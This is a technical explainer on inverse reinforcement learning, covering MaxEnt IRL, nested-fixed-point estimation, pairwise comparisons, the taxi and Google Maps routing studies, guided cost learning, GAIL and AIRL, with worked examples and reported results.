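For a task with $T$ steps, the backward pass starts at the end, where no reward remains and the soft value $V_T$ is zero in every state. (On a road map, every place except the destination gets a final value of minus infinity, which rules out routes that don't end there.) The pass then works backward one step at a time, using the soft Bellman equations to compute $Q_t$ from $V_{t+1}$, and then both $V_t$ and the policy $\pi_t$ from $Q_t$.

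The forward pass follows that policy from the start. If $D_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$, then $D_0=p_0$ and

$$D_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Adding up the features, weighted by these probabilities, gives the second term of the gradient:

$$\mu(\pi_w)=\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The outer loop moves $w$ a small step in the direction $\mu_E-\mu(\pi_w)$, and both passes start again.

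In the three-route example, each row of the earlier table of updates requires one backward pass to compute the values of the fork and A, and one forward pass to compute the direct road's share.

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, each step of the backward pass averages over up to $S$ next states for every action in every state, which takes about $S^2A$ operations. The forward pass takes the same number. A road network needs far fewer, because each turn leads to exactly one segment. The Pittsburgh map has about 300,000 segments and 900,000 turns, so one step takes roughly 900,000 operations instead of 270 billion.

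If the task never ends, the algorithm repeats the backward step until the values converge. Each repetition multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so reducing the error to a thousandth of its initial size takes up to 66 repetitions when $\gamma=0.9$ and nearly 700 when $\gamma=0.99$.

Both passes use the transition probabilities. The backward pass needs them even for actions the expert never took, because the likelihood depends on how good those alternatives were. A road map provides these probabilities directly, but they are not readily available in most other environments.

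### An approximation in the published procedure

In 2021, Snoswell and colleagues reported that the procedures Ziebart's group published in 2008 and 2010 compute the expected visits only approximately. Ziebart confirmed this to them. Most of the implementations available online followed the published versions.

The earlier choice between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble on +3 or −3 shows one source of error. Under the trajectory model, the expert gambles 79 per cent of the time and almost always wins, so about 79 per cent of trajectories should end in a win. The 2008 backward pass correctly computes the 79 per cent probability of gambling, but the forward pass then uses the real, fair coin, so only 39 per cent of trajectories end in a win. A fair coin is more realistic, but the result is no longer the gradient of the likelihood the procedure is supposed to maximise.

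Snoswell and colleagues compute the visits exactly. For each transition, they multiply the total weight of all beginnings that lead to it, the weight of the transition itself, and the total weight of all endings that can follow. Dividing this product by the partition function gives a probability. If the longest demonstration has $L$ steps, the basic version takes about $S^2AL^2$ operations. Padding shorter demonstrations with a dummy state reduces this to $S^2AL$.

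They compared the procedures on a 16-square frozen lake where a move can go in an unintended direction. With each procedure, they learned a reward from 50 demonstrations, found the best policy for it, and measured how much true value that policy lost, summed over all the squares. The loss was 55 with exact visits, 634 with the 2008 procedure and 597 with the 2010 one.

The group also tested 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. Training took about eight hours on a 24-core workstation. The exact algorithm predicted routes best, while the 2008 procedure did far worse than choosing the shortest route. The 2008 procedure's use of one long fixed horizon, in place of trips of different lengths, may contribute to its poor result. Random transitions cannot explain it, because transitions on the road network are deterministic.

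### Rust's nested fixed point

Economists have used the same two loops since the 1980s. In John Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm, the outer loop searches for the reward parameters with the highest likelihood, and for each trial value the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations. The solution is a fixed point because substituting it into the equations returns the same values. The likelihood can also include the observed transitions, so the bus-engine data can be used to estimate both Harold Zurcher's preferences and how quickly the buses add mileage.

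The inner loop takes most of the time, and economists typically speed it up with Newton's method. Each round solves a set of linear equations for the exact soft value of the current policy, then replaces the policy with the softmax of the resulting Q-values. For the engine manager in the previous section, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a starting guess of zero, Newton's method gets both soft values within 0.01 of the solution in three rounds, while plain repetition takes more than 70.

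However, Rawat and Rust note that each Newton step requires on the order of $S^3$ operations. That is negligible for two states but comes to about $2.7\times10^{16}$ operations for 300,000, unless the solver can exploit the fact that each road connects to only a few others.

In 2012, Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd proposed treating the soft Q-values as additional unknowns, which a single optimiser adjusts together with the reward parameters, subject to the soft Bellman equations. Su and Judd reported that this was much faster than Rust's algorithm, but Rawat and Rust say that the comparison used plain repetition for the inner loop. With Newton's method, the two approaches take about the same time, and the nested one is faster on test problems with large samples. Rust is not a neutral judge, but the explanation is plausible because repetition is slow when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Other economists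 use two-step estimators that solve the planning problem at most once.

### Why pairwise comparisons need no inner loop

Suppose that, instead of watching trips, we show someone two trajectories and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses the same exponential rule as MaxEnt IRL:

$$P(\tau_1\text{ preferred to }\tau_2)=\frac{\exp R(\tau_1)}{\exp R(\tau_1)+\exp R(\tau_2)}.$$

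The normaliser has only two terms. If the person prefers $\tau_1$, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\big(1-P(\tau_1\text{ preferred to }\tau_2)\big)\,\big(\nabla R(\tau_1)-\nabla R(\tau_2)\big),$$

which depends only on the two trajectories in front of the person. It involves no policy and no transition probabilities.

If the driver compares the direct road with the first side street and prefers the direct road three times in four, the estimate of $\theta$ is $\log3=1.10$. This matches the estimate from the recorded trips, where the model's shares for these two roads, 60 and 20 per cent, are also in a ratio of three to one. However, a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories that the environment allows, while a comparison is a choice between two options that the experimenter supplies.

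Anyone who wants a policy must still plan with the learned reward, but only once, after the reward has stopped changing. Comparisons also take people more effort than demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer point out that a carmaker can collect demonstrations cheaply from its customers' ordinary driving, while answering questions about preferences takes additional thought.

### Taxis in Pittsburgh

In their taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues also reduced the options by comparing each trip only with a limited set of reasonably good routes. This saved time and left fewer routes that went in circles.

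The data covered more than 3,000 hours of driving by Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks. The GPS readings were sparse, so Ziebart and colleagues matched them to roads with a particle filter, which tracks many guesses about a car's position at once. They split the traces wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of these as too short, too noisy or too circular, then trained on a fifth of the remainder, about 1,850 trips, and tested on the rest.

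The reward's 22 features counted the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, plus the number of left turns, right turns, hard turns and straight crossings. Each trip had its own destination and therefore its own planning problem.

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
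| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Hard-Q model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Hard-Q model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

MaxEnt IRL beat all the other methods by a statistically significant margin. The two hard-Q rows use the same learned weights, so label bias in choosing the route accounts for only 0.4 points of the difference, and the weights account for the remaining 1.1. The gain over predicting the fastest route is 6.4 points, although even the best method reached a 90 per cent match on only about half the trips.

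The weights can also be interpreted as times. Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds, with interstate driving fixed at 65 miles per hour, and found a penalty of 1.4 seconds for each additional road segment, whatever its length. This counts against routes made up of many short roads.

The same backward pass can guess where a driver is going. Suppose the driver has gone from A to some point C, and let $V_g$ be the soft values for destination $g$. By Bayes' theorem,

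$$P(g\mid\text{route so far})\;\propto\;P(g)\,\exp\big(V_g(C)-V_g(A)\big),$$

where $P(g)$ is how common the destination is. The reward already collected between A and C is the same for every destination, so it cancels. A westward drive lowers the soft value for destinations in the east, which makes them less likely. Ziebart and colleagues tested this on trips to five places around the city.

### Google Maps

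*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied IRL to a road network with 200 million states. The data came from two weeks of navigation by Google Maps users, with 110 million trips for training and another 10 million for testing. The average car trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments. The features included predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type.

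Barnes and colleagues considered ranking the five or so routes that Google Maps already returned for each trip. A shortlist like this, similar to the one in Pittsburgh, would have made the computation trivial, but they rejected the idea because the route the driver took was often not on it. They kept the full network and looked for ways to plan on it with less computation.

The first speedup is possible because no road has a positive reward, so Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, can find the best route to the destination from everywhere on the map. The usual backward pass starts with a value only at the destination, and this information spreads by one segment per sweep. Barnes and colleagues instead start each location with the value of its best route, which is already close to the soft value. This made training 16 per cent faster with no loss of accuracy, and it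 does not change the final answer.

Changing the model of the expert saves more time. In their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), the driver chooses by the softmax rule for the first $H$ steps and then takes the best route for the rest of the trip. With $H=0$ this is maximum margin planning, with $H=1$ it is the hard-Q model, and with no limit on $H$ it is the soft-Q model. On the three-route map, where a trip has at most two choices, $H=2$ already gives the soft-Q model. In Google's tests $H=10$ was the most accurate, and it trained 70 per cent faster than ordinary MaxEnt IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh nearby alternatives and rely on a rough plan for the rest, but the accuracy gain is too small to be much evidence about psychology.

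RHIP also avoids a failure of the exact method. Suppose a driver next to the destination can either arrive, at no cost, or circle one of two blocks at a cost of $c$ per lap. The partition function is

$$Z=1+2e^{-c}+(2e^{-c})^2+\dots,$$

because there are $2^n$ ways to make $n$ laps. The sum is finite only if $c>\log2\approx0.69$. Below that, the number of longer routes grows faster than their weights shrink, and the model predicts endless circling. On a real map, the corresponding condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponentiated rewards, leaving out the destination, stays below 1. Barnes and colleagues saw the loss jump when rewards came close to zero, and had to control it with careful starting values and learning rates. With a finite $H$ the problem cannot occur, since the driver eventually takes the best route.

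They also divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each, in parallel. Data from one region therefore can't improve the reward for another, although they found that preferences differ enough between regions that each reward does worse outside its own. Within each region they compressed the map. Splitting junctions that have many exits into several simpler ones loses nothing. Merging a road that has only one exit with the next road is exact for a linear reward but approximate for a neural network. Together these changes made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on accuracy.

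Two other ideas failed. A standard eigenvector solver was numerically unstable because soft values far from the destination correspond to tiny numbers, and the solver got their relative sizes wrong. Solving the forward pass directly as a set of linear equations was faster only on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes.

The final model still took 1.4 GPU-years to train. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the recommended route exactly matched the driver's on 49.6 per cent of car trips, up from 42.8 per cent with the baseline, a relative gain of 16 per cent. The 24 per cent gain at the top of the published range is for mopeds and scooters, and it covers only nine test cities because Barnes and colleagues had no worldwide data for those vehicles. The overlap between recommended and actual car routes rose less, from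 69.1 to 72.1 per cent.

In the nine cities, the baseline matched 42.7 per cent of car trips exactly.

| Reward model | Maximum margin | Hard-Q | Soft-Q | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in the features | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| One parameter per road segment | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus one parameter per segment | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

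The choice between the hard-Q, soft-Q and RHIP models hardly matters. RHIP's lead over the soft-Q model in the last row is 0.23 points (p = 0.051), but giving every road segment its own parameter adds about 4 points. These parameters account for nearly all of the model's 360 million, and some correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, a road was marked as private on the map because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large bonus for that segment that cancelled the penalty.

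Giving each street its own parameter is useful for navigation, but it loses some of the advantage of learning a reward. A parameter for one street in Nottingham doesn't apply to a new street, whereas a weight on road type does. The system can still plan for any destination. Google can compute the reward of each segment once, store it, and use a fast search to find the best route for each request. A policy would need different action probabilities for every destination.

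### Robots and unknown environments

A road network is a favourable case because its states can be listed, and its transitions are known and deterministic. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. With only 10 values per variable, there are $10^{14}$ states, and storing one soft value for each would take about 800 terabytes.

A cleverer algorithm cannot remove this difficulty in general. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that, in the worst case, the cost of finding the value function to within an error of $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as

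$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2d_s+d_a},$$

where $d_s$ and $d_a$ are the numbers of continuous state and action variables. For an arm with 14 state variables and 7 motor commands the exponent is 35, so halving the error multiplies this bound by about 34 billion. Particular problems can be much easier than the worst case, and neural networks can often approximate a value function well, but then the inner loop no longer gives an exact answer.

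The transition probabilities are often unknown too. Nobody has a table of what happens when a gripper pushes a cup at every possible angle. Demonstrations can't fill this gap because they only show what followed the expert's own actions, and the backward pass also requires the outcomes of the actions the expert didn't take.

The robot could instead learn the soft-Q policy by trial and error, which requires no such table. Gleave and Toyer call this extremely resource-intensive, and the robot would have to do it again after every reward update. The methods that brought IRL to robotics therefore estimate the second term of the gradient from samples of a learned policy, which they improve only a little between reward updates.

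## How the likelihood becomes a game between reward and policy

A half-trained policy is useful for estimating the likelihood because the soft value is a maximum over policies. Any policy gives a lower bound on the soft value, and a better policy gives a tighter bound.

To see how tight, take any policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_r$ be the soft-Q policy for reward $r$ at temperature 1. Since $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)=V_{\text{soft}}(s)+\log\pi_r(a\mid s)$, averaging over the actions of $\pi$ gives

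$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big)=V_{\text{soft}}(s)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Now substitute the soft Bellman equation for $Q_{\text{soft}}$ and add up the discounted terms along the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. The intermediate soft values cancel on average, which leaves

$$J_r(\pi)+H_{\text{causal}}(\pi)=V_{\text{soft}}(s_0)-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tD_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

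A KL divergence is never negative, and all of these are zero when $\pi=\pi_r$, so the left-hand side can reach $V_{\text{soft}}(s_0)$ but not exceed it. If $J_r(\pi_E)$ is the expert's average discounted reward, the log-likelihood $J_r(\pi_E)-V_{\text{soft}}(s_0)$ becomes

$$L(r)=\min_\pi\big[J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)-H_{\text{causal}}(\pi)\big].$$

Maximising the likelihood is therefore a game. One player adjusts the reward to raise the expert's score above the learner's, and the other adjusts the policy to maximise reward plus entropy.

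For the driver, let $p$ be the share of trips on which the learner takes the direct road, and $H(p)$ the entropy when it splits the rest evenly. The quantity in brackets is

$$F(\theta,p)=(0.6-p)\,\theta-H(p).$$

At $\theta=\log3$ and $p=0.6$, $F$ equals −0.95. Changing $\theta$ alone has no effect because the first term stays zero, and changing $p$ alone increases $F$, which the policy player minimizes. This point is called a saddle point because neither player can gain by moving alone.

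The formula also gives the error caused by a policy that isn't fully trained. If $\theta$ is already $\log3$ but the learner still chooses evenly among the three routes, the estimated log-likelihood is −0.81, which is too high by the KL divergence of 0.14. The estimated gradient is $0.6-1/3=0.27$ instead of zero, so the next update moves $\theta$ past its correct value.

### Full solutions and partial steps

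A method can be nested, adversarial or neither, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. Nested and adversarial methods can search for the same saddle point, but they approach it differently.

A nested method solves the policy fully for each reward before it updates the reward. Gleave and Toyer call this dual ascent when each reward update is a single gradient step. Because the policy is always the best response to the current reward, the update follows the true gradient of $L$, and the game reduces to ordinary maximisation. An adversarial method instead updates the reward and the policy in partial steps, each computed against the current version of the other. These steps take much less computation, but the version each one is computed against is about to change.

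The inner loop can also optimize the reward instead of the policy. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes an earlier algorithm for rewards $w\cdot\phi$ with weights of length at most 1. For any policy, the best weights point in the direction $\mu_E-\mu(\pi)$, so the algorithm can solve for the reward exactly and take only a small step on the policy.

The word "inner" can therefore be confusing. In the algorithms of Ziebart and Rust, the inner loop solves for the policy. "Guided Cost Learning", described below, presents its method as learning the cost in the inner loop of a policy search. In formulas, the inner problem is the second of the two optimizations, so it is over the policy in $\max_r\min_\pi$ and over the reward in $\min_\pi\max_r$.

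### Does it matter who moves first?

In the driver's game, the value of $F$ is −0.95 whichever player commits first. If the reward player commits first, its best choice is $\theta=\log3$. If the policy player commits first, it has to choose $p=0.6$, since any other share would let the reward player increase $F$ without limit.

Ho and Ermon prove that the two orders agree for any problem with finitely many states and actions. As in the matching problem, they replace the policy with its occupancy measure $\rho$. The possible occupancy measures form a closed, bounded and convex set. The objective is convex in $\rho$ and linear in the reward, or concave in the reward if we subtract a convex penalty on it. A standard minimax theorem then lets us swap the minimum and the maximum.

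The theorem requires each player to search a whole convex set, which neural networks do not allow. A network of fixed size may be able to represent two policies but not the one whose occupancy measure is their average. As an extreme case, suppose the policy player can take the direct road on only 50 or 70 per cent of trips, and $\theta$ must lie between −5 and 5. The value is −0.93 if the reward player commits first and −0.54 if the policy player does, so there is no saddle point. When the policy player is at 50 per cent, the reward player should raise $\theta$. The policy player should then switch to 70 per cent, after which the reward player should lower $\theta$ again.

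Real networks are less coarse than this, and a very large one can closely approximate any policy. Even then, the objective is neither convex in the policy network's weights nor concave in the reward network's weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient steps will reach the saddle point.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, used partial policy steps to bring MaxEnt IRL to a real robot. They began with the trajectory model and wrote its partition function as an average over trajectories from a sampling distribution $q$:

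$$Z=\sum_\tau\exp R(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{\exp R(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right].$$

Dividing by $q(\tau)$ corrects for drawing some trajectories more often than others. The ratio is called an importance weight, and the same weights turn the sampled trajectories into an estimate of the second term of the likelihood's gradient. (The paper works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.)

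The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that covers all the trajectories, but a poor $q$ makes it very noisy. At $\theta=\log3$, the three routes have exponentiated rewards of 3, 1 and 1, so $Z=5$. If only 1 per cent of trips drawn from $q$ take the direct road, a direct trip has weight $3/0.01=300$ and a side-street trip has weight $1/0.495=2.02$. In that case, 37 per cent of batches of 100 trips contain no direct trip, and they give an estimate of 2.02 for $Z$.

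If $q$ is instead the 60-20-20 split, every weight is $3/0.6=1/0.2=5$, and a single trip gives the exact answer. So the ideal sampler is the policy the inner loop was supposed to compute. Earlier sampling methods fixed $q$ in advance, but guided cost learning improves it as the reward changes.

Each round has three steps:

1. The robot runs its current controller a few times (five in the simulated tasks), and the new trajectories join a pool of all the earlier ones.
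2. The algorithm updates a reward network with importance-weighted gradients from batches of this pool.
3. It fits a local linear model of the physics to the latest trajectories and uses it to improve the controller for the new reward.

In the third step, a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new controllers keeps the controller from changing too quickly or becoming tuned to a bad early estimate of the reward.

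The pool of samples must also include the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues report that without them, the objective often became unbounded when batches were small. If a batch contains nothing that resembles a demonstration, the network can raise the demonstration's reward without raising the estimate of $Z$, and so improve the apparent fit indefinitely. They also had to restrict the reward network by penalising rewards that changed unevenly along a trajectory and, in tasks with a goal, rewards that failed to increase steadily during a demonstration. These penalties are based on knowledge of the tasks, not on the maximum-entropy principle.

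The group tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations in which a person guided the arm by hand. In one task, the robot had to place a dish in a rack. In the other, it had to pour almonds into a cup that it located by camera. In the dish task, a cost function that the researchers wrote themselves made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: policy trained with the reward | Guided cost learning: new policy trained on the finished reward |
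|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The 84.7 per cent figure matters most if the goal is to have the robot pour almonds, but the 34 per cent figure matters more if the goal is to learn a reward. On the harder task, the learned reward was reliable only near the trajectories the robot had sampled, so a new policy that started elsewhere could go wrong. Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost function in such cases, but doing so gives up one of the main reasons for using IRL.

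### A discriminator that contains the policy

In the same year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues showed in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) that guided cost learning is a kind of generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce imitations of some data, such as photographs, that a discriminator mistakes for real. The discriminator learns to tell the two apart by estimating the probability that an example is real.

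In IRL, the real data are the expert's trajectories, with density $p(\tau)$, and the generator is the policy, with density $q(\tau)$. If real and generated trajectories are equally common, the best discriminator is $D=p/(p+q)$. A photograph generator usually can't report the probability of its own output, so an ordinary GAN has to learn the whole ratio. A policy can report this probability, which leaves only $p$ to learn. Putting the MaxEnt model in its place gives

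$$D(\tau)=\frac{\tfrac1Z\exp R(\tau)}{\tfrac1Z\exp R(\tau)+q(\tau)},\qquad \log\frac{D(\tau)}{1-D(\tau)}=R(\tau)-\log Z-\log q(\tau).$$

The discriminator's loss is $-\mathbb{E}_p[\log D]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D)]$. Let $\mu$ be an equal mixture of expert and policy trajectories, and let $m(\tau)=\frac{1}{2Z}\exp R(\tau)+\frac12q(\tau)$ be the model's estimate of its density. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $Z$ to zero gives

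$$Z=\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\exp R(\tau)}{m(\tau)}\right],$$

which is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function from a pool that includes the demonstrations. For the parameters of the reward, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_p[\nabla R]+\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\tfrac1Z\exp R(\tau)}{m(\tau)}\,\nabla R\right].$$

This is the gradient of the negative log-likelihood, with the second term estimated by importance sampling. If the policy minimises $\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D)-\log D]$, the log-odds formula makes this loss equal to $\log Z-\mathbb{E}_q[R]-H(q)$, so the policy maximises reward plus entropy. The discriminator therefore has the same role as the reward player.

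Including $q$ in the discriminator lets it recover the reward at any stage of training. With an ordinary discriminator for the driver's trips, the log-odds for the direct road are 1.10 higher than for a side street while the learner still chooses evenly, which happens to be the right $\theta$. Once the learner matches the driver, the log-odds are zero for every route. Adding $\log q$ to the log-odds gives a difference of 1.10 in both cases.

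If the policy's probabilities can be computed, one can maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations directly, as behavioural cloning does. Finn and colleagues argue that this forces a policy with limited flexibility to compromise. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the policy can only choose one average steering angle, plus some noise. Cloning spreads the policy over both groups and steers towards the obstacle. A reward network can give the middle a low score, and a policy trained on this reward can settle on one side.

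The equivalence was a theoretical result, and an algorithm based directly on it performed poorly. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) built what they believed was the first implementation, which they called GAN-GCL. It was effective only on a pendulum, the simplest of the four tasks, and on a simulated four-legged "ant" it scored 461 compared with the expert's 1,538. A discriminator that classifies whole trajectories overfits easily because each demonstration counts as only one example. Later adversarial methods classify single steps instead.

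### GAIL

Ho and Ermon reached a similar algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from a different starting point. If the reward can be any function of state and action, with no penalty on its complexity, then the only policy that leaves the reward player no advantage is one whose occupancy measure exactly matches the expert's. Exact matching is a bad target when there are only a few recorded trajectories in a large environment, because most state-action pairs never appear in the data and the policy could never visit them.

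They therefore subtracted a convex penalty $\psi(r)$ from the objective. With the policy player moving first, the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi\Big[-H_{\text{causal}}(\pi)+\max_r\Big(\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big)\Big].$$

For each policy, the inner maximum measures the distance between the expert's occupancy measure and the policy's, and the penalty $\psi$ determines which distance. For example, if $\psi$ is zero for rewards $w\cdot\phi$ with $\|w\|\le1$ and infinite for all others, the maximum is $\|\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\|$, which Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is designed to reduce. Their approach scales well, but it imitates the expert fully only if the features are the right ones.

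GAIL's penalty allows any positive reward:

$$\psi(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\log\big(1-e^{-r(s_t,a_t)}\big)\Big)\Big].$$

It looks arbitrary until we write the reward as $r=-\log(1-D)$ for some $D$ between 0 and 1. Then $1-e^{-r}=D$, and the penalty's first term cancels the expert's reward. What the reward player maximises is

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big).$$

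This is the objective of a classifier that separates the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. (In the original paper $D$ is high for the learner's pairs, so the formulas look reversed.) For each pair, setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

Substituting this back gives, up to a constant and a scale factor, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence from each distribution to their midpoint. It stays finite even when one distribution assigns zero probability to a pair that the other includes, so unseen pairs no longer make the objective infinite.

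GAIL alternates between gradient steps on a discriminator network and steps on a policy network. The policy step uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. It nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target.

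GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it needed about as much interaction with the environment as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward. Ho and Ermon also set the entropy weight to zero for every task except the reaching one, which made GAIL's link to MaxEnt IRL looser than the derivation suggests. Without the entropy term, the algorithm still matches occupancy measures, but the policy player's best response is no longer a soft-Q policy.

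### What GAIL's discriminator ends up knowing

If training succeeds, $\rho_\pi=\rho_E$ and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Before that, its log-odds are $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. Kang points out that this is a comparison between the expert and the current learner, not a reward. A state-action pair scores highly when the learner visits it much less often than the expert does, and its score falls to zero once the learner visits it equally often.

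For the driver, the reward $-\log(1-D)$ is $\log2\approx0.69$ for every action at the end of training. The direct route takes one action and each side-street route takes two, so the driver earns twice as much reward on a side-street route. A soft-Q policy trained from scratch on this reward would therefore take the direct road on only 20 per cent of trips, instead of 60.

This is no problem for imitation, because the successful policy is still there. But the discriminator is not useful on a new map or for a robot with a different body.

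### AIRL

Fu and colleagues wanted the speed of GAIL and a reward that would survive a change of environment. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), puts the policy's action probability inside a discriminator of single steps:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-f(s,a,s')}}.$$

The policy receives the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)=f(s,a,s')-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ at each step, so it maximises the total of $f$ plus the policy's causal entropy. When the policy matches the expert and the discriminator outputs 0.5, $f$ must equal $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$.

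Unlike the constant at the end of GAIL, this explains the expert's behaviour. Unfortunately, it is the log-policy reward, which can fail when actions lead somewhere new. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward for the state and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The hope is that $h$ will absorb the value of the future and leave the true reward in $g$. Fu and colleagues proved that this happens under the following conditions:

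- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does $g$.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- Any two states are connected by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can follow the same state in one step.
- Training has reached the exact optimum, where $f=\log\pi_E$.

The proof is short. With a state-only reward and certain outcomes, $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=r(s)+\gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')-V_{\text{soft}}(s)$. Let $\Delta=h-V_{\text{soft}}$. Setting $f$ equal to this expression and rearranging gives

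$$g(s)-r(s)-\Delta(s)=-\gamma\,\Delta(s').$$

The left-hand side does not depend on the next state, so $\Delta$ must have the same value at every state that can follow $s$. Because the chains link all states, $\Delta$ equals the same constant $c$ everywhere. Therefore $h=V_{\text{soft}}+c$ and $g=r+(1-\gamma)c$, the true reward plus a constant.

For the expert who chose between an exit worth 2 and an exit worth 0, the optimal $f$ is −0.13 for one action and −2.13 for the other. Both actions start in the same state, so only $h$ at the exits can explain the difference, and $g$ must therefore be 2 higher at the better exit. If the exits are swapped, AIRL's reward correctly predicts that the expert will take action $a$ 12 per cent of the time, whereas the log-policy reward still predicts 88 per cent.

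### Which conditions can fail?

Kang shows that each of these conditions is necessary to the argument. If the expert in the exit example likes action $a$ and does not care about the exits, the training data are the same, so AIRL still assigns the reward to the exit and its prediction is wrong after the swap. If $g$ depended on the action, it could represent this preference, but the full shaping ambiguity would return.

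The third condition fails for the robot that alternates between black and white squares. From any square, all the squares it can reach in one step have the same colour, so $\Delta$ can take one value on black squares and another on white squares, and the ambiguity remains.

Chance causes a different problem. Suppose an expert can toss a fair coin for a prize worth 2 or do nothing, and tosses 73 per cent of the time. Winning and losing follow the same action, so $f$ has to equal the same $\log\pi_E$ for both, which forces $h$ to be equal at the two outcomes. The best fit then gives winning and losing a reward of 1 each. The discriminator outputs exactly 0.5 and the policy matches the expert, but the learned reward implies that the expert doesn't care whether it wins. In larger random environments, these constraints can conflict, so that no choice of $g$ and $h$ fits the expert.

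Kang describes a 2024 variant that replaces $h(s')$ with its average over the possible next states, using a learned model of the environment. This removes the conflict but not necessarily the ambiguity. In the coin example, rewards of 2 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1, and we cannot tell from the expert's choices which pair is right.

### The ant with two bad legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small, randomly generated problems with 16 states. With a state-only $g$, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on the recovered reward in a new environment did as well as one trained on the true reward. When $g$ also depended on the action, the policy trained in the new environment was only slightly better than random.

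The larger test used the simulated ant. AIRL learned a reward from demonstrations by an ant with four working legs. The experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. These are the average scores over five runs:

| Method | Score with two disabled legs |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
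| New policy trained on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| New policy trained on GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's old policy, with no further training | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn forwards and crawl on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. With the other methods, it did not move forwards at all. This is good evidence that the reward contained something about the goal as well as the original gait. But the ant's score was 41 per cent of the score achieved with the true reward, so the recovered reward was far from equivalent to the true one.

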